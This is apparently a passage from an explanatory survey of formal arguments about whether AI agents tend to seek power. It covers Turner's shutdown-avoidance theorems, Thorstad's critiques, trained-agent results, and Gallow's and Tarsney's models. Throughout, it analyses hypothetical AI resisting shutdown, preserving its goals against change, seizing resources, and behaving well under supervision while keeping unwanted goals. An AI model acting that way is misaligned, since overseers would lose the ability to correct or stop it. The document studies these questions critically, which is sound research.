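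By the same count, the patient robot also passes up bench A three times in four, and it would be just as likely to pass up a single state in which it ruled the world forever. Shutdown is special only because it closes off every other option, and an agent with unknown goals probably wants one of those. Keeping options open can also be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a robot in a room with a vase tends not to smash the vase right away because the damage can't be undone.

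Turner and colleagues state that their results don't prove that a superintelligence will seek power. The results cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, whereas real tasks are rarely fully observable and trained systems are rarely optimal. They do suggest that a real agent with an optimal policy would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Tarsney adds that theorems of this family assume an agent whose goal adds up separate rewards over time.

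The theorems answer the complaint about human instincts by showing that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any urge to dominate or survive. Thorstad's three objections concern the harder question of how often actual agents will have such a reason.

### Dreamland

Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states, doing something like counting sheep, but can never leave.

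If we replace the hallway robot's off state with a Dreamland of nine states, it has twelve places where it could stay forever, nine of them harmless. With independent rewards, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland with probability 9/12, so there is a 75% chance that a patient robot will go there and stay. The earlier count gave a 75% chance that it would refuse to be switched off, and in both cases we know nothing about what it wants.

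Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then people could easily avert the danger by telling their AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them about equally. He sympathises with the second answer, but if nine dream states can count as roughly one, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

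A defender could say that Dreamland isn't merely a new description of shutdown, because it gives the robot real choices that a switched-off robot lacks. This is true, but choices between states matter only if the robot cares which one it gets. The percentages depend on that as well as on the number of states:

| Lasting states | How the robot values them | Patient robot picks off state or Dreamland |
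|---|---|---|
| Off state, three benches | all independently | 25% |
| Nine dream states, three benches | all independently | 75% |
| Nine dream states, three benches | all dream states alike | 25% |
| Off state, three benches | all benches alike | 50% |

In the last row, the robot doesn't care which bench it stands at, so the three benches count as one option and it is as likely to prefer being off as being on.

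So before counting outcomes, we have to know which differences between them the agent cares about. That depends on its final goals, which the count was supposed to work without knowing. A defender can still argue that the real world contains far more outcomes an agent might care about than any off state does, and this seems plausible. But that argument is about the world and likely goals, both of which the theorem takes as given.

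### From shutdown to disempowerment

Thorstad also objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise, a problem he calls premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is about agents pursuing their goals far enough to disempower humanity. The theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown matters a great deal if a system is already trying to disempower people, because it answers the suggestion that they could just turn the system off. But that is a later stage of the argument.

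One could argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open would disempower people, because it needs as many resources as possible and people might use those resources to take options away. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, replies that ending human control might also remove options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Even if it didn't, an agent could value open options to some extent without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

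POWER in the theorem's formula is the agent's ability to achieve its own goals, and an agent can have plenty of it without having any power over people. Thorstad points out that an agent that put itself in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales would also count as seeking power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of "if, when, or why" optimal policies tend to disempower other agents. The hallway robot, for example, seeks power by walking into an anteroom, but it can't disempower anyone because there is nobody else in its world.

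In some worlds, the two kinds of power would coincide. If operators were standing by the benches, ready to switch the robot off, the robot might have to disable them to keep its options open. But the model would then have to include the operators, what they could do, and what the robot would lose by attacking them. The theorem covers such a model only if attacking leads to the larger set of options, and someone would have to show that it does.

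### Values an agent could have had

Thorstad's third objection is that the rearranged rewards counted in the vote have no influence on what the robot does. Suppose a robot values being off at 10 and the benches at 5, 3 and 0. It switches itself off because it maximises the rewards it actually has, even though 18 of the 24 rearrangements of those rewards would have kept it running. Thorstad calls this lack of influence the motivational inertness of permuted values.

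The rearrangements would still matter if they showed which values the robot could easily have ended up with. If its rewards had been drawn at random, we would be lucky to have a robot that accepts shutdown, and we should expect about 75 of the next hundred we built to resist. Thorstad thinks this is the natural reading of the worry, but that nothing in the model supports it, because the model includes no training or learning of values.

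His example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added as options, three of the four outcomes are crimes, so three quarters of the possible rearrangements of his values rank a crime highest. But having many ways to attack old ladies doesn't make most people more likely to do it.

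This seems right as a criticism of the count. Thorstad goes further, saying that a superintelligence would need much less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But it could conclude this without being motivated by it, and the two sides disagree about whether training would produce the motivation. Even if the count is poor evidence that training will go wrong, training may still go wrong. His 2024 paper has a more modest version of the point, which he calls designer neutrality. At most, we can learn from the theorem what to expect if nobody used any judgement in designing the agent, but we want to know what will happen given the choices designers really make.

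Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They note that the vote counts every rearrangement equally, although some are more likely to come up in practice, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward bad power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and the theorem doesn't support it or depend on it.

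### Agents that are not optimal

A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption that the agent plans perfectly and relies instead on a property called retargetability. A decision procedure has settings, such as a utility function or the reward its designers use in training. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to the first set, rearranging those settings would lead it to the second.

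"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" introduces its result with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three endings: death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. An agent that values these at 10, 5 and 0 chooses death. If the values of death and the cherry are swapped, it chooses the cherry, and if the values of death and the apple are swapped, it chooses the apple. Each assignment of values that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival, so at least two thirds of the assignments that favour either death or survival favour survival. More generally, if each assignment that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct counterparts that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many assignments favour the larger set. The 2021 paper had proved only that at least as many assignments favour the larger set as the smaller one, and had left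 open whether having many suitable swaps would guarantee a bigger margin.

The new condition covers a wide variety of agents, including simple learners that try actions, estimate their rewards and settle on the best one. It excludes an agent that always goes to the ghost whatever its settings, but it includes one that ignores its settings and picks one of the three endings at random. This random agent survives two times in three, so it "tends to seek power" by this standard, even though it has no goals that power could help with. Its tendency comes from the fact that more of the endings leave it alive, and has nothing to do with whether staying alive is useful.

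Turner and Tadepalli also consider a harder case, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. They ask whether a trained agent will leave the first room if its training rewards it for the items it holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If the key is worth more than the sword, an agent may stay in the first room. If the sword is worth more, an agent that knows how to get it will leave. But DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores so badly that it never gets out of the first room, so no choice of item rewards can retarget it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is probably highly retargetable.

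This leads to their most worrying suggestion, that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a method that can train an agent for many different tasks is more useful than one that can't. They wrote in 2022 that the learning agents of the time posed little danger because those agents couldn't learn the complicated series of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. On this view, that safety would disappear as agents became more capable.

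This result improves on the first theorem because it doesn't assume that a future AI will plan perfectly. It doesn't answer Thorstad's third objection, however, because it is still based on counting rearranged settings and doesn't show which ones designers will choose. Retargetability even helps designers in one respect. If changing the settings can make an agent that accepts shutdown resist it, a different change may reverse this, and a company training an AI does not choose its settings at random. But the company chooses the rewards and has much less control over what the system learns from them. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, but they label this as speculation.

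### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept that training shapes an agent's goals but may not make it pursue the reward its designers used. So they consider only the "training-compatible goal set", which contains the reward functions under which everything the agent learned to do in training was the best thing to do.

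The set of goals that fit an agent's training can include goals that nobody intended. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit this training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. Suppose its goal makes shutdown the best choice. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep revisiting, because in this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of those other states creates a new goal, under which the agent avoids shutdown because it can collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on. The new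 goal fits the training exactly as well as the old one, because the swap changes nothing about the states the agent saw in training.

If n states work for this swap, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that oppose it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is 75% with three such states, as in the hallway, and 99% with 99 states.

This theorem about trained agents seems to be what Thorstad asked for, but it depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list and hope that others will relax. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent is patient. They also assume that once the agent is in the new situation, it can't reach any state it visited in training, and that training picks its goal at random from the training-compatible set, with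 every goal equally likely.

The result depends mostly on the last two assumptions. Together they mean that training doesn't affect how the agent values anything in the new situation. Even if the agent had learned from a million examples to leave people's property alone, in the model its attitude to property in an unfamiliar building would still be drawn at random. Real learning systems carry over patterns from what they have seen, sometimes well and sometimes badly. The CoinRun agent carried over the wrong pattern, but it didn't start seeking out some arbitrary piece of wall, though plenty of goals like that would have fitted its training equally well.

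The ban on negative rewards also matters, because an agent that received a small negative reward for every step it stayed on, and no positive reward to offset it, would do best to shut down at once.

The theorem shows that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out resistance to shutdown in other situations, so a clean training record isn't proof of safety. But it doesn't show that 99% of real systems with clean records would resist, because nobody has shown that training is equally likely to produce every goal consistent with that record.

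A defender could argue that training is biased towards dangerous goals, which would make an even draw too optimistic. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes an argument of this type. A system with far-reaching unwanted goals would behave well in training for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. The high rewards for this behaviour would strengthen the goals that led to it. This explains how such goals might survive and grow, which counting permutations does not. But the process can begin only if the system already has the unwanted goals and understands its supervisors well enough to act on them.

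### Turner's change of mind

Turner became one of the sharpest critics of the first result. In the abstract of a June 2022 doctoral thesis that included the theorems, Turner (2022) took them to suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction", because most of the goals it could have conflict with human ones. Eleven months later, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post presenting the first result. In the note, Turner calls the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

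According to the note, the post gives a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward does. In the theorem, the reward function is what the agent wants, but in training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust the numbers inside a network, making some behaviour more likely. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli had already warned that training on a reward doesn't ensure that the network will try to get that reward in situations unlike its training. For example, a dog given biscuits for sitting may come to like sitting, its owner, or the kitchen where it was trained. If a network similarly comes to pursue something other than its reward, a theorem about perfect reward-seekers won't tell us much about it.

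This undermines the use of the first theorem to predict what trained networks will do, but it doesn't affect the mathematics. The theorem could still be useful if a network developed a goal of its own and planned well for it. One could then apply the same count to that goal instead of to the training reward, but would again face all the problems about which goals are likely and which outcomes they distinguish.

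In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay of March 2024, Turner argued that there was no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's existence without anyone setting them a large-scale task. But he still had other worries, including states misusing AI, competitive pressure to hand economic decisions to machines, and people turning models into agents to carry out very large projects. In that last case, somebody would have given the system a goal that power helps achieve, and the argument for expecting it to seek power would start from that goal instead of from a count of all the goals it might have had.

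## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

Gallow and Tarsney have both studied what we could predict about a superintelligence's choices if we knew only that it was perfectly rational. Like Turner and colleagues, they let the agent's goals vary at random and ask how often a given choice is best. But they don't use Turner's Markov decision processes, so their agents can want anything, not just a running total of rewards. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", while Tarsney finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the version about power.

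### Desires drawn at random

Gallow calls his imaginary superintelligence Sia. He describes its desires with a function that gives a score to every world Sia might be in, where a world is a complete history of everything that happens. The better a world satisfies Sia's desires, the higher its score. He grants Bostrom two assumptions that he thinks people could fairly dispute. One is that Sia has desires at all. The other is that, unless someone designs those desires carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. (You might think that a machine trained to do a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked out of a hat.)

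A random draw needs rules, and Gallow uses three:

1. We expect the same score, on average, from every world.
2. A world's score is as likely to be a given distance above that average as the same distance below it.
3. The scores are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

He then sets a low bar for calling an act convergent. Sia must have more than a 1/n chance of choosing it, where n is the number of available acts. With four acts, one with a 30% chance would count, even though Sia probably won't choose it.

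When there are only two acts to choose from, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. Any set of desires can be reversed, so that a world scoring three points above average scores three points below. An agent that loved paperclips would then hate them just as much, and its preference between the two acts would also reverse. Under Gallow's rules, the original and reversed desires are equally likely, so neither act is favored overall. If we know only that Sia can seize a power station or leave it alone, we should give each option a probability of one half.

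With three or more acts, some can be likelier than others, but Gallow proves that none of the chances can fall below

1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. To be chosen, an act has to beat n − 1 rivals. It has an even chance against each, and beating some of them makes it more likely to beat the rest. This minimum applies to the most peaceful act on the menu and equally to the most destructive.

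The minimum holds only in what Gallow calls grand-world decisions. In these, each possible world can come about through only one act, because a full description of the world includes which act Sia chose. In a small-world decision, the same outcome can come about in several ways, and Sia's preferences in the model can't depend on which. Gallow thinks real decisions are grand-world ones. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might resent having to stop to turn people into raw materials. Describing the outcomes only by how many digits it ends up with rules out this possibility by assumption.

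### Three biases that remain

Gallow finds that even with random desires, Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later.

To derive the bias against chance, he also assumes that the scores all follow the same bell curve. Suppose one act leads to a single known world, while each of two other acts is a coin toss between two worlds. A coin toss is worth the average of two scores, and averages tend to be closer to the middle than single scores are. The certain act is therefore more likely to be unusually good or unusually bad. It comes out best about 37% of the time, compared with 32% for each of the coin tosses. (It also comes out worst about 37% of the time, but then Sia just doesn't choose it.) In general, an act's chance of being best rises with

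‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is 1 for the certain act and about 0.71 for each coin toss.

It is hard to derive Bostrom's list from this. Sia can't foresee what it will decide once it is smarter, so cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance, and keeping a strange and disruptive new machine running might too. Sia also isn't clearly biased towards getting rid of people. A world without them might be more predictable, but Gallow points out that a plan to get rid of them depends on how they respond, which could easily make it less predictable than the alternatives.

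The bias towards keeping its desires is closer to what Bostrom predicted. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. If it changes its desires, it will end up in the world where it has new desires and chooses a. If it keeps them, it can pick the better of two worlds, one with a and one with b. If the scores are independent and all follow the same distribution, each of the three worlds is equally likely to be the one Sia likes best, so it keeps its desires two times in three.

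This calculation allows for Sia to like or dislike having its desires changed. If it cared only about a and b, the bias toward keeping its desires would be slightly stronger. Half of all possible Sias would prefer b and keep their desires to get it. The other half would get a whether or not they kept their desires. If they decided by tossing a coin, 75% of all possible Sias would keep their desires.

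Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but he doesn't think it holds in every decision. For example, if Sia wants only to press a certain button, it may have to press the button even if doing so changes what it wants. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation at all.

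The bias towards later choices appears in a game where Sia is offered one prize a day. It can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Say there are five prizes and Sia must take the fifth if it gets that far. If the scores again share a distribution, each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favourite. Sia takes the first prize only if it likes that one best, so it waits on day one 80% of the time.

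Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent facing a series of choices should pick a whole plan at the start and stick to it, or choose each step based on what it predicts it will want to do later. In this game, both kinds of agent wait 80% of the time. But we still know almost nothing about how the game will end, because Sia has a 20% chance of leaving with each prize.

### Russian roulette

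Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a bias towards having more choices later isn't a bias towards staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again.

If the game has only one round, Sia is as likely to play as to take the safe option, because there are only two acts. If it has two rounds, and the scores follow the same bell curve as before, Sia plays the first round about 64% of the time. Playing now leads to two plans (stop after one round, or go on to the second), while the safe option is only one, so the best plan is more likely to begin with pulling the trigger, even though dying is no more attractive than it was in the one-round game.

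The example is contrived, since in most real situations dying ends an agent's choices and staying safe doesn't. But it shows that the bias is towards choices that *could* lead to more choices, even if they might also lead to none. Thorstad draws on this to distinguish a bias towards preserving options from a bias towards making them as likely as possible to remain. Whether Sia tries to survive depends on the decision it faces, and Gallow doesn't claim to know which decisions a superintelligence would face most often. He found a natural way to assign probabilities to possible desires, but not to possible decisions.

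He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who have to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but it would be unwise to bet on either. Even if the biases made Sia somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both might be very improbable. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

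### Acts that improve an agent's position

When Gallow posted a draft of his paper on an online forum, commenter Jeremy Gillen objected that none of its models contained anything like the acts on Bostrom's list. Instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later, and a single choice between two acts includes no later stage. In a reply collected in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Gallow wrote that he wanted to prove things about every decision, rather than about any particular one.

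Gillen then sharpened the objection with the example of an agent that can either make a million small changes to the world or first improve its technology and then make 999,999 larger ones. By Gallow's result, any one plan that starts with the improvement is as likely to be preferred as any one plan that doesn't. But nearly all the *best* plans could still start with the improvement, and that is what people mean by instrumental convergence.

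In a much smaller version, a cart stands on a long straight track and has three moves. On each move, it can go one place left, go one place right, or stay put. It can instead use its first move to fit a better motor, after which each step left or right covers three places. The agent driving the cart has 36 possible plans, nine of which start with fitting the motor.

Suppose the agent cares only about where the cart ends up, and wants it as far left or as far right as possible, with each direction equally likely. The old motor can move the cart up to three places, and the new one up to six. Every such agent fits the new motor first. But of any two plans that end in different places, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, because half of the agents want the cart to go left and half want it to go right. So Gillen is right that all the agents can take the same first step even when either of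 any two plans is equally likely to be preferred.

These agents obey Gallow's first two rules but break the rule that scores are independent, because an agent that likes having the cart five places to the right also likes having it six places to the right. If we restore independence by giving each of the 36 complete histories its own random score from the same distribution, the agent fits the motor 25% of the time, no more often than it makes any other first move. Such an agent has preferences, but hardly anything we would recognise as a goal, since it may love a history that ends six places to the right and hate another that ends there by a slightly different route.

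Gallow's own results can favour the motor, though for a different reason. If the new motor let the agent choose how far to go on each move, up to three places, 49 of the 76 possible plans would begin by fitting it. The bias towards later choices would then lead the agent to fit it about 64% of the time. But real technology often has unpredictable results, and the bias against chance would make the agent less likely to adopt it. His results don't show which bias is stronger outside toy examples.

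Gallow would defend the independence rule by saying that he tried to assume as little as possible about what Sia wants. In another forum reply, he asked people who disliked his distribution to suggest a better one, which seems reasonable. If we expect an agent to want as much as possible of something, we can predict much more confidently that it will improve its technology, but that prediction rests partly on what we have assumed about its goals.

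### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney starts with a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes, until each path reaches one of a fixed list of final outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. Roughly, the agent has more power at one position in the tree than at another if it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from there.

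He too gives the agent random goals, but assumes less about them than Gallow does. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and swapping them between outcomes doesn't change the probability of an assignment. The only pattern he rules out is indifference between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or follow a particular distribution. If two options have the same expected utility, the agent picks between them at random.

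Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between a position with more power and one with less:

- Power is **weakly** convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose more of it as less.
- It is **strictly** convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more of it.
- It is **absolutely** convergent if the agent chooses more of it with probability 1.

Which of these holds depends on what counts as a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney considers four possibilities.

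| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

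When one option includes everything another offers, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to take the more inclusive one. For example, given a choice between a voucher for coffee and a voucher for either coffee or tea, a tea drinker will take the second. A coffee drinker has no reason to prefer either and will choose at random, so the agent is more likely to take the second voucher but not certain to.

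Suppose an agent faces three equally likely outcomes, and someone offers it a machine that can move five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Because no outcome is already certain or impossible, the agent can gain by moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one, unless it values all three equally. We can predict that it will take the machine even if we don't know which outcome it likes best.

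Tarsney adds the permuted versions because an agent that can get tea or coffee seems to have more power than one that can get only lemonade, even though neither can get what the other can. Permuted inclusion lets us compare them by treating lemonade as if it were coffee. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the position with more power, but it needn't be more likely. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes:

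| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Going down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Going down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going up offers one lottery and going down offers two, the first of which matches the lottery from going up if we swap the labels A and B. Going down therefore gives the agent more power. But an agent that prefers A goes up, and an agent that prefers B goes down. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would go down anyway, so the split between up and down stays at 50/50.

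Permuted interiority avoids this problem because the more powerful position has room for adjustment in every direction. Some agents that would otherwise be almost indifferent between the two positions can use that room to get something slightly better, so they choose the more powerful one. The choice still isn't certain. If one position offers a fixed 80% chance of A, and the other offers a range of lotteries in which B always has about an 80% chance, an agent that strongly prefers A will take the fixed lottery even though it gives less power.

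Gallow had complained that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney admits that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but he thinks they matter because they imply that agents will take risks to gain power. Suppose the agent in the machine example values its three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. Its expected utility is 0.5 without the machine and 0.55 with it, so it should accept up to a 9% risk of being stuck with the worst outcome in return for the machine.

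Tarsney also thinks these kinds of power cover several items on the usual lists. A living agent can do nothing, as a dead one must, or do something else, so survival offers every lottery that death does and usually more. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Money, energy and computing power come closest to interiority, although he admits that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to say that they help with every possible end.

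### Positions that power cannot rank

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so one position rarely includes everything available in another. Tarsney proves that unless we know more about the agent's goals, no way of scoring positions by power, such as the agent's average ability to bring about an event, lets us predict in every case that agents will tend to choose the higher score.

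His proof compares two positions. With ten outcomes, for example, an agent in the first position can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a 1/9 chance each. In the second position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine with a 1/12 chance each.

| Agent | Can eliminate one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
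| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. If most random agents are easy to please, we should predict that they will choose to eliminate an outcome, and if most are hard to please, we should predict the opposite. Tarsney's assumptions are consistent with both cases. So any definition of power that doesn't take into account where the agents' goals come from will either leave some positions unranked or sometimes give the wrong prediction.

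Gallow's stronger assumptions do allow a prediction here. If the ten utilities are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, most agents will choose to boost an outcome, because raising one outcome's probability from 1/10 to 1/4 is usually worth more than removing a 1/10 chance of another. But the prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that utilities are distributed this way, and rationality doesn't require them to be.

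### When near-absolute power is within reach

This difficulty shrinks as the available power increases. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the example with ten outcomes, absolute power would give both agents an expected utility of 1, which is as good as elimination for the agent that is easy to please and four times as good as a boost for the other. No position could be better for any expected utility maximiser, whatever its goals, because it could always bring about the outcome it wants most.

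Absolute power is probably impossible, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change. For example, suppose an agent's utilities range from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its favourite. If it can bring about any outcome with probability 0.99, it can achieve an expected utility of at least 0.99.

Tarsney says the most interesting calculation would be how often random agents seek power when they will probably fail and failure would be very bad for them. He leaves this to future research, but one simple case is easy to work out. Suppose there are a great many outcomes, with utilities drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. If the agent does nothing, all the outcomes are equally likely, so its expected utility is about 0.5. If it seeks absolute power and succeeds, it gets its favourite outcome, worth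 about 1. If it fails, its operators shut it down.

| Chance of success | Share that try, if shutdown is one more random outcome | Share that try, if shutdown is always the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | None |
| 10% | 56% | None |
| 30% | 71% | None |
| 60% | Nearly all | Nearly all |

If the chance of success is good, almost every agent will try in both columns. If it is poor, the answer depends on how the agent values shutdown. The 51% in the top row comes from treating shutdown as one more random outcome. About half of all random agents then prefer shutdown to what they would get by doing nothing, so they don't mind failing. They would be nearly as willing to try if they had no chance of success at all, so the 51% doesn't show that they are power-hungry in the usual sense.

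Tarsney's argument is most useful if we expect a superintelligence to have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even then, he makes an exception for agents that already expect a very good result without such power, or that would have to sacrifice a lot to seek it. If future AI systems instead live in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful people get nowhere near absolute power and have to give up a quiet private life to pursue it, we can infer relatively little about them from the argument.

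An agent can also have this kind of power without having taken it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't give way, which is what people usually expect of a misaligned superintelligence. But Tarsney doesn't prove anything about when seeking power would involve disempowering others.

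### Why the two analyses disagree

Gallow and Tarsney disagree most clearly about survival. Gallow says that we shouldn't give better than even odds to Sia acting to preserve its life, while Tarsney thinks his results partly vindicate the claim that survival is a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney's argument assumes that a living agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. This is impossible in a grand-world decision, because a history in which the agent survives and does nothing differs from one in which it dies, and the agent might prefer either. For the same reason, neither inclusion nor interiority can rank two acts in a grand-world decision.

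When the agent cares about the route, the bias towards having more options weakens but can persist. In Gallow's desire-change example, the chance of keeping the old desires falls from 75% to 67%. The permuted kinds of power can also still apply, because they don't require the two positions to share outcomes. Permuted inclusion implies that a random agent in the prize game is at least as likely to wait as to take the first prize, which is consistent with Gallow's 80% chance of waiting.

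Tarsney discusses agents that have preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent, he says, it seems as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it, so on balance it might still be more likely to choose power. He grants that no kind of power would then be absolutely convergent, because we couldn't rule out an aversion strong enough to outweigh everything else.

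A reader might say that grand-world decisions are not more realistic in every respect, since people often care little about how they get what they want.

That objection has some force. A system that wants paperclips may not mind how it gets them, and small-world models describe it quite well. They describe an agent that objects to theft less well, because it cares a lot whether it buys a factory or steals one. So choosing between the two kinds of model partly means guessing the agent's goals.

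Both analyses can underestimate convergence among agents that always want more of something. Suppose the agent's first move is either to fit the cart with the better motor or to go one place left. Either way, the cart could end up in any of five places. Tarsney's permuted relations treat the places as interchangeable, so by his standard the two positions give equal power and a random agent is equally likely to choose either. Gallow's independent scores also give even odds. But every agent that wants the cart as far away as possible will fit the motor. Both analyses can also overestimate convergence, since an agent that wants the cart to stay where it is has no use for the motor.

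Thorstad reads Gallow as showing that nobody can establish a worrying kind of power-seeking without substantive assumptions about what the agents are like and what they want. Tarsney's result about unrankable positions suggests the same, although his argument about near-absolute power shows that the assumptions can sometimes be modest. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who also cite Gallow, write that the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments "remains under investigation".

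Gallow and Tarsney also address different questions. Gallow tests Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the *default* outcome, and a slight bias in an agent's choices is far too weak to support that. Tarsney asks whether there is a tendency worth worrying about. He says a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough for concern, though he doesn't claim the chance is that high. He gives no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he says they could turn out to have values that predictably make them uninterested in power, or that make their power harmless.

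## How limited goals, constraints and flexible planning change the inference

An agent that has a small job to finish, or one that refuses to break the law, seems much less likely to seek power than the paperclip maker. But a limit that restrains an agent with something to lose may not restrain one that can take what it wants without losing anything.

### Small goals and short horizons

Bostrom argues in a footnote that an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips might not stop after making them, because it can never be completely certain that it has made 32 that meet the specification. It could use spare resources to check repeatedly, and keep acquiring more resources to run more checks. Each check would help less than the one before, but an expected utility maximiser carries on until another action has higher expected utility.

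Suppose an agent that wants 32 paperclips is 99.9% sure after its first count that it has them, and each further check halves the remaining doubt by letting it find and fix mistakes. The first of these checks adds 0.0005 to its expected utility, the second adds 0.00025, and the tenth adds slightly less than a millionth. The gain never reaches zero, but if each check also reduces the agent's utility by one millionth, it stops after nine. Even a slight preference for inactivity would therefore lead this agent to leave the rest of the universe alone. Bostrom's argument applies only if there is "no relevant cost" to the agent, as he says himself.

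Finishing a task can also make an agent more willing to take risks. In the earlier break-even calculation, the agent with one task usually did best to leave the extra computers alone, because a failed seizure would have ended the task. Once the paperclips are in their box, a failed seizure may not set the agent's goal back at all. If its operators would respond by switching it off and leaving the paperclips where they are, and it cares about nothing else, then even a tiny chance of getting more computers to check the paperclips is worth taking.

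Designers could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing the paperclips. This agent has no need to check its work endlessly. But the rule also permits a plan that begins with taking over a steelworks, if that plan has at least a 95% chance of success. The agent's choice then depends on which acceptable plan it thinks of first. The easiest plan might even be to build a second machine without this limit and let that machine do the work.

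Short horizons also help, because gaining power usually takes time. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, imagines an AI that wants paperclips in the long run and staples in the next five minutes, and suggests that it might just make the staples. He thinks systems with short horizons could do a lot of useful work, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour. But a short horizon doesn't rule out seizing resources that can be taken quickly. An agent with an hour to finish a calculation could still take over somebody else's processors for forty minutes.

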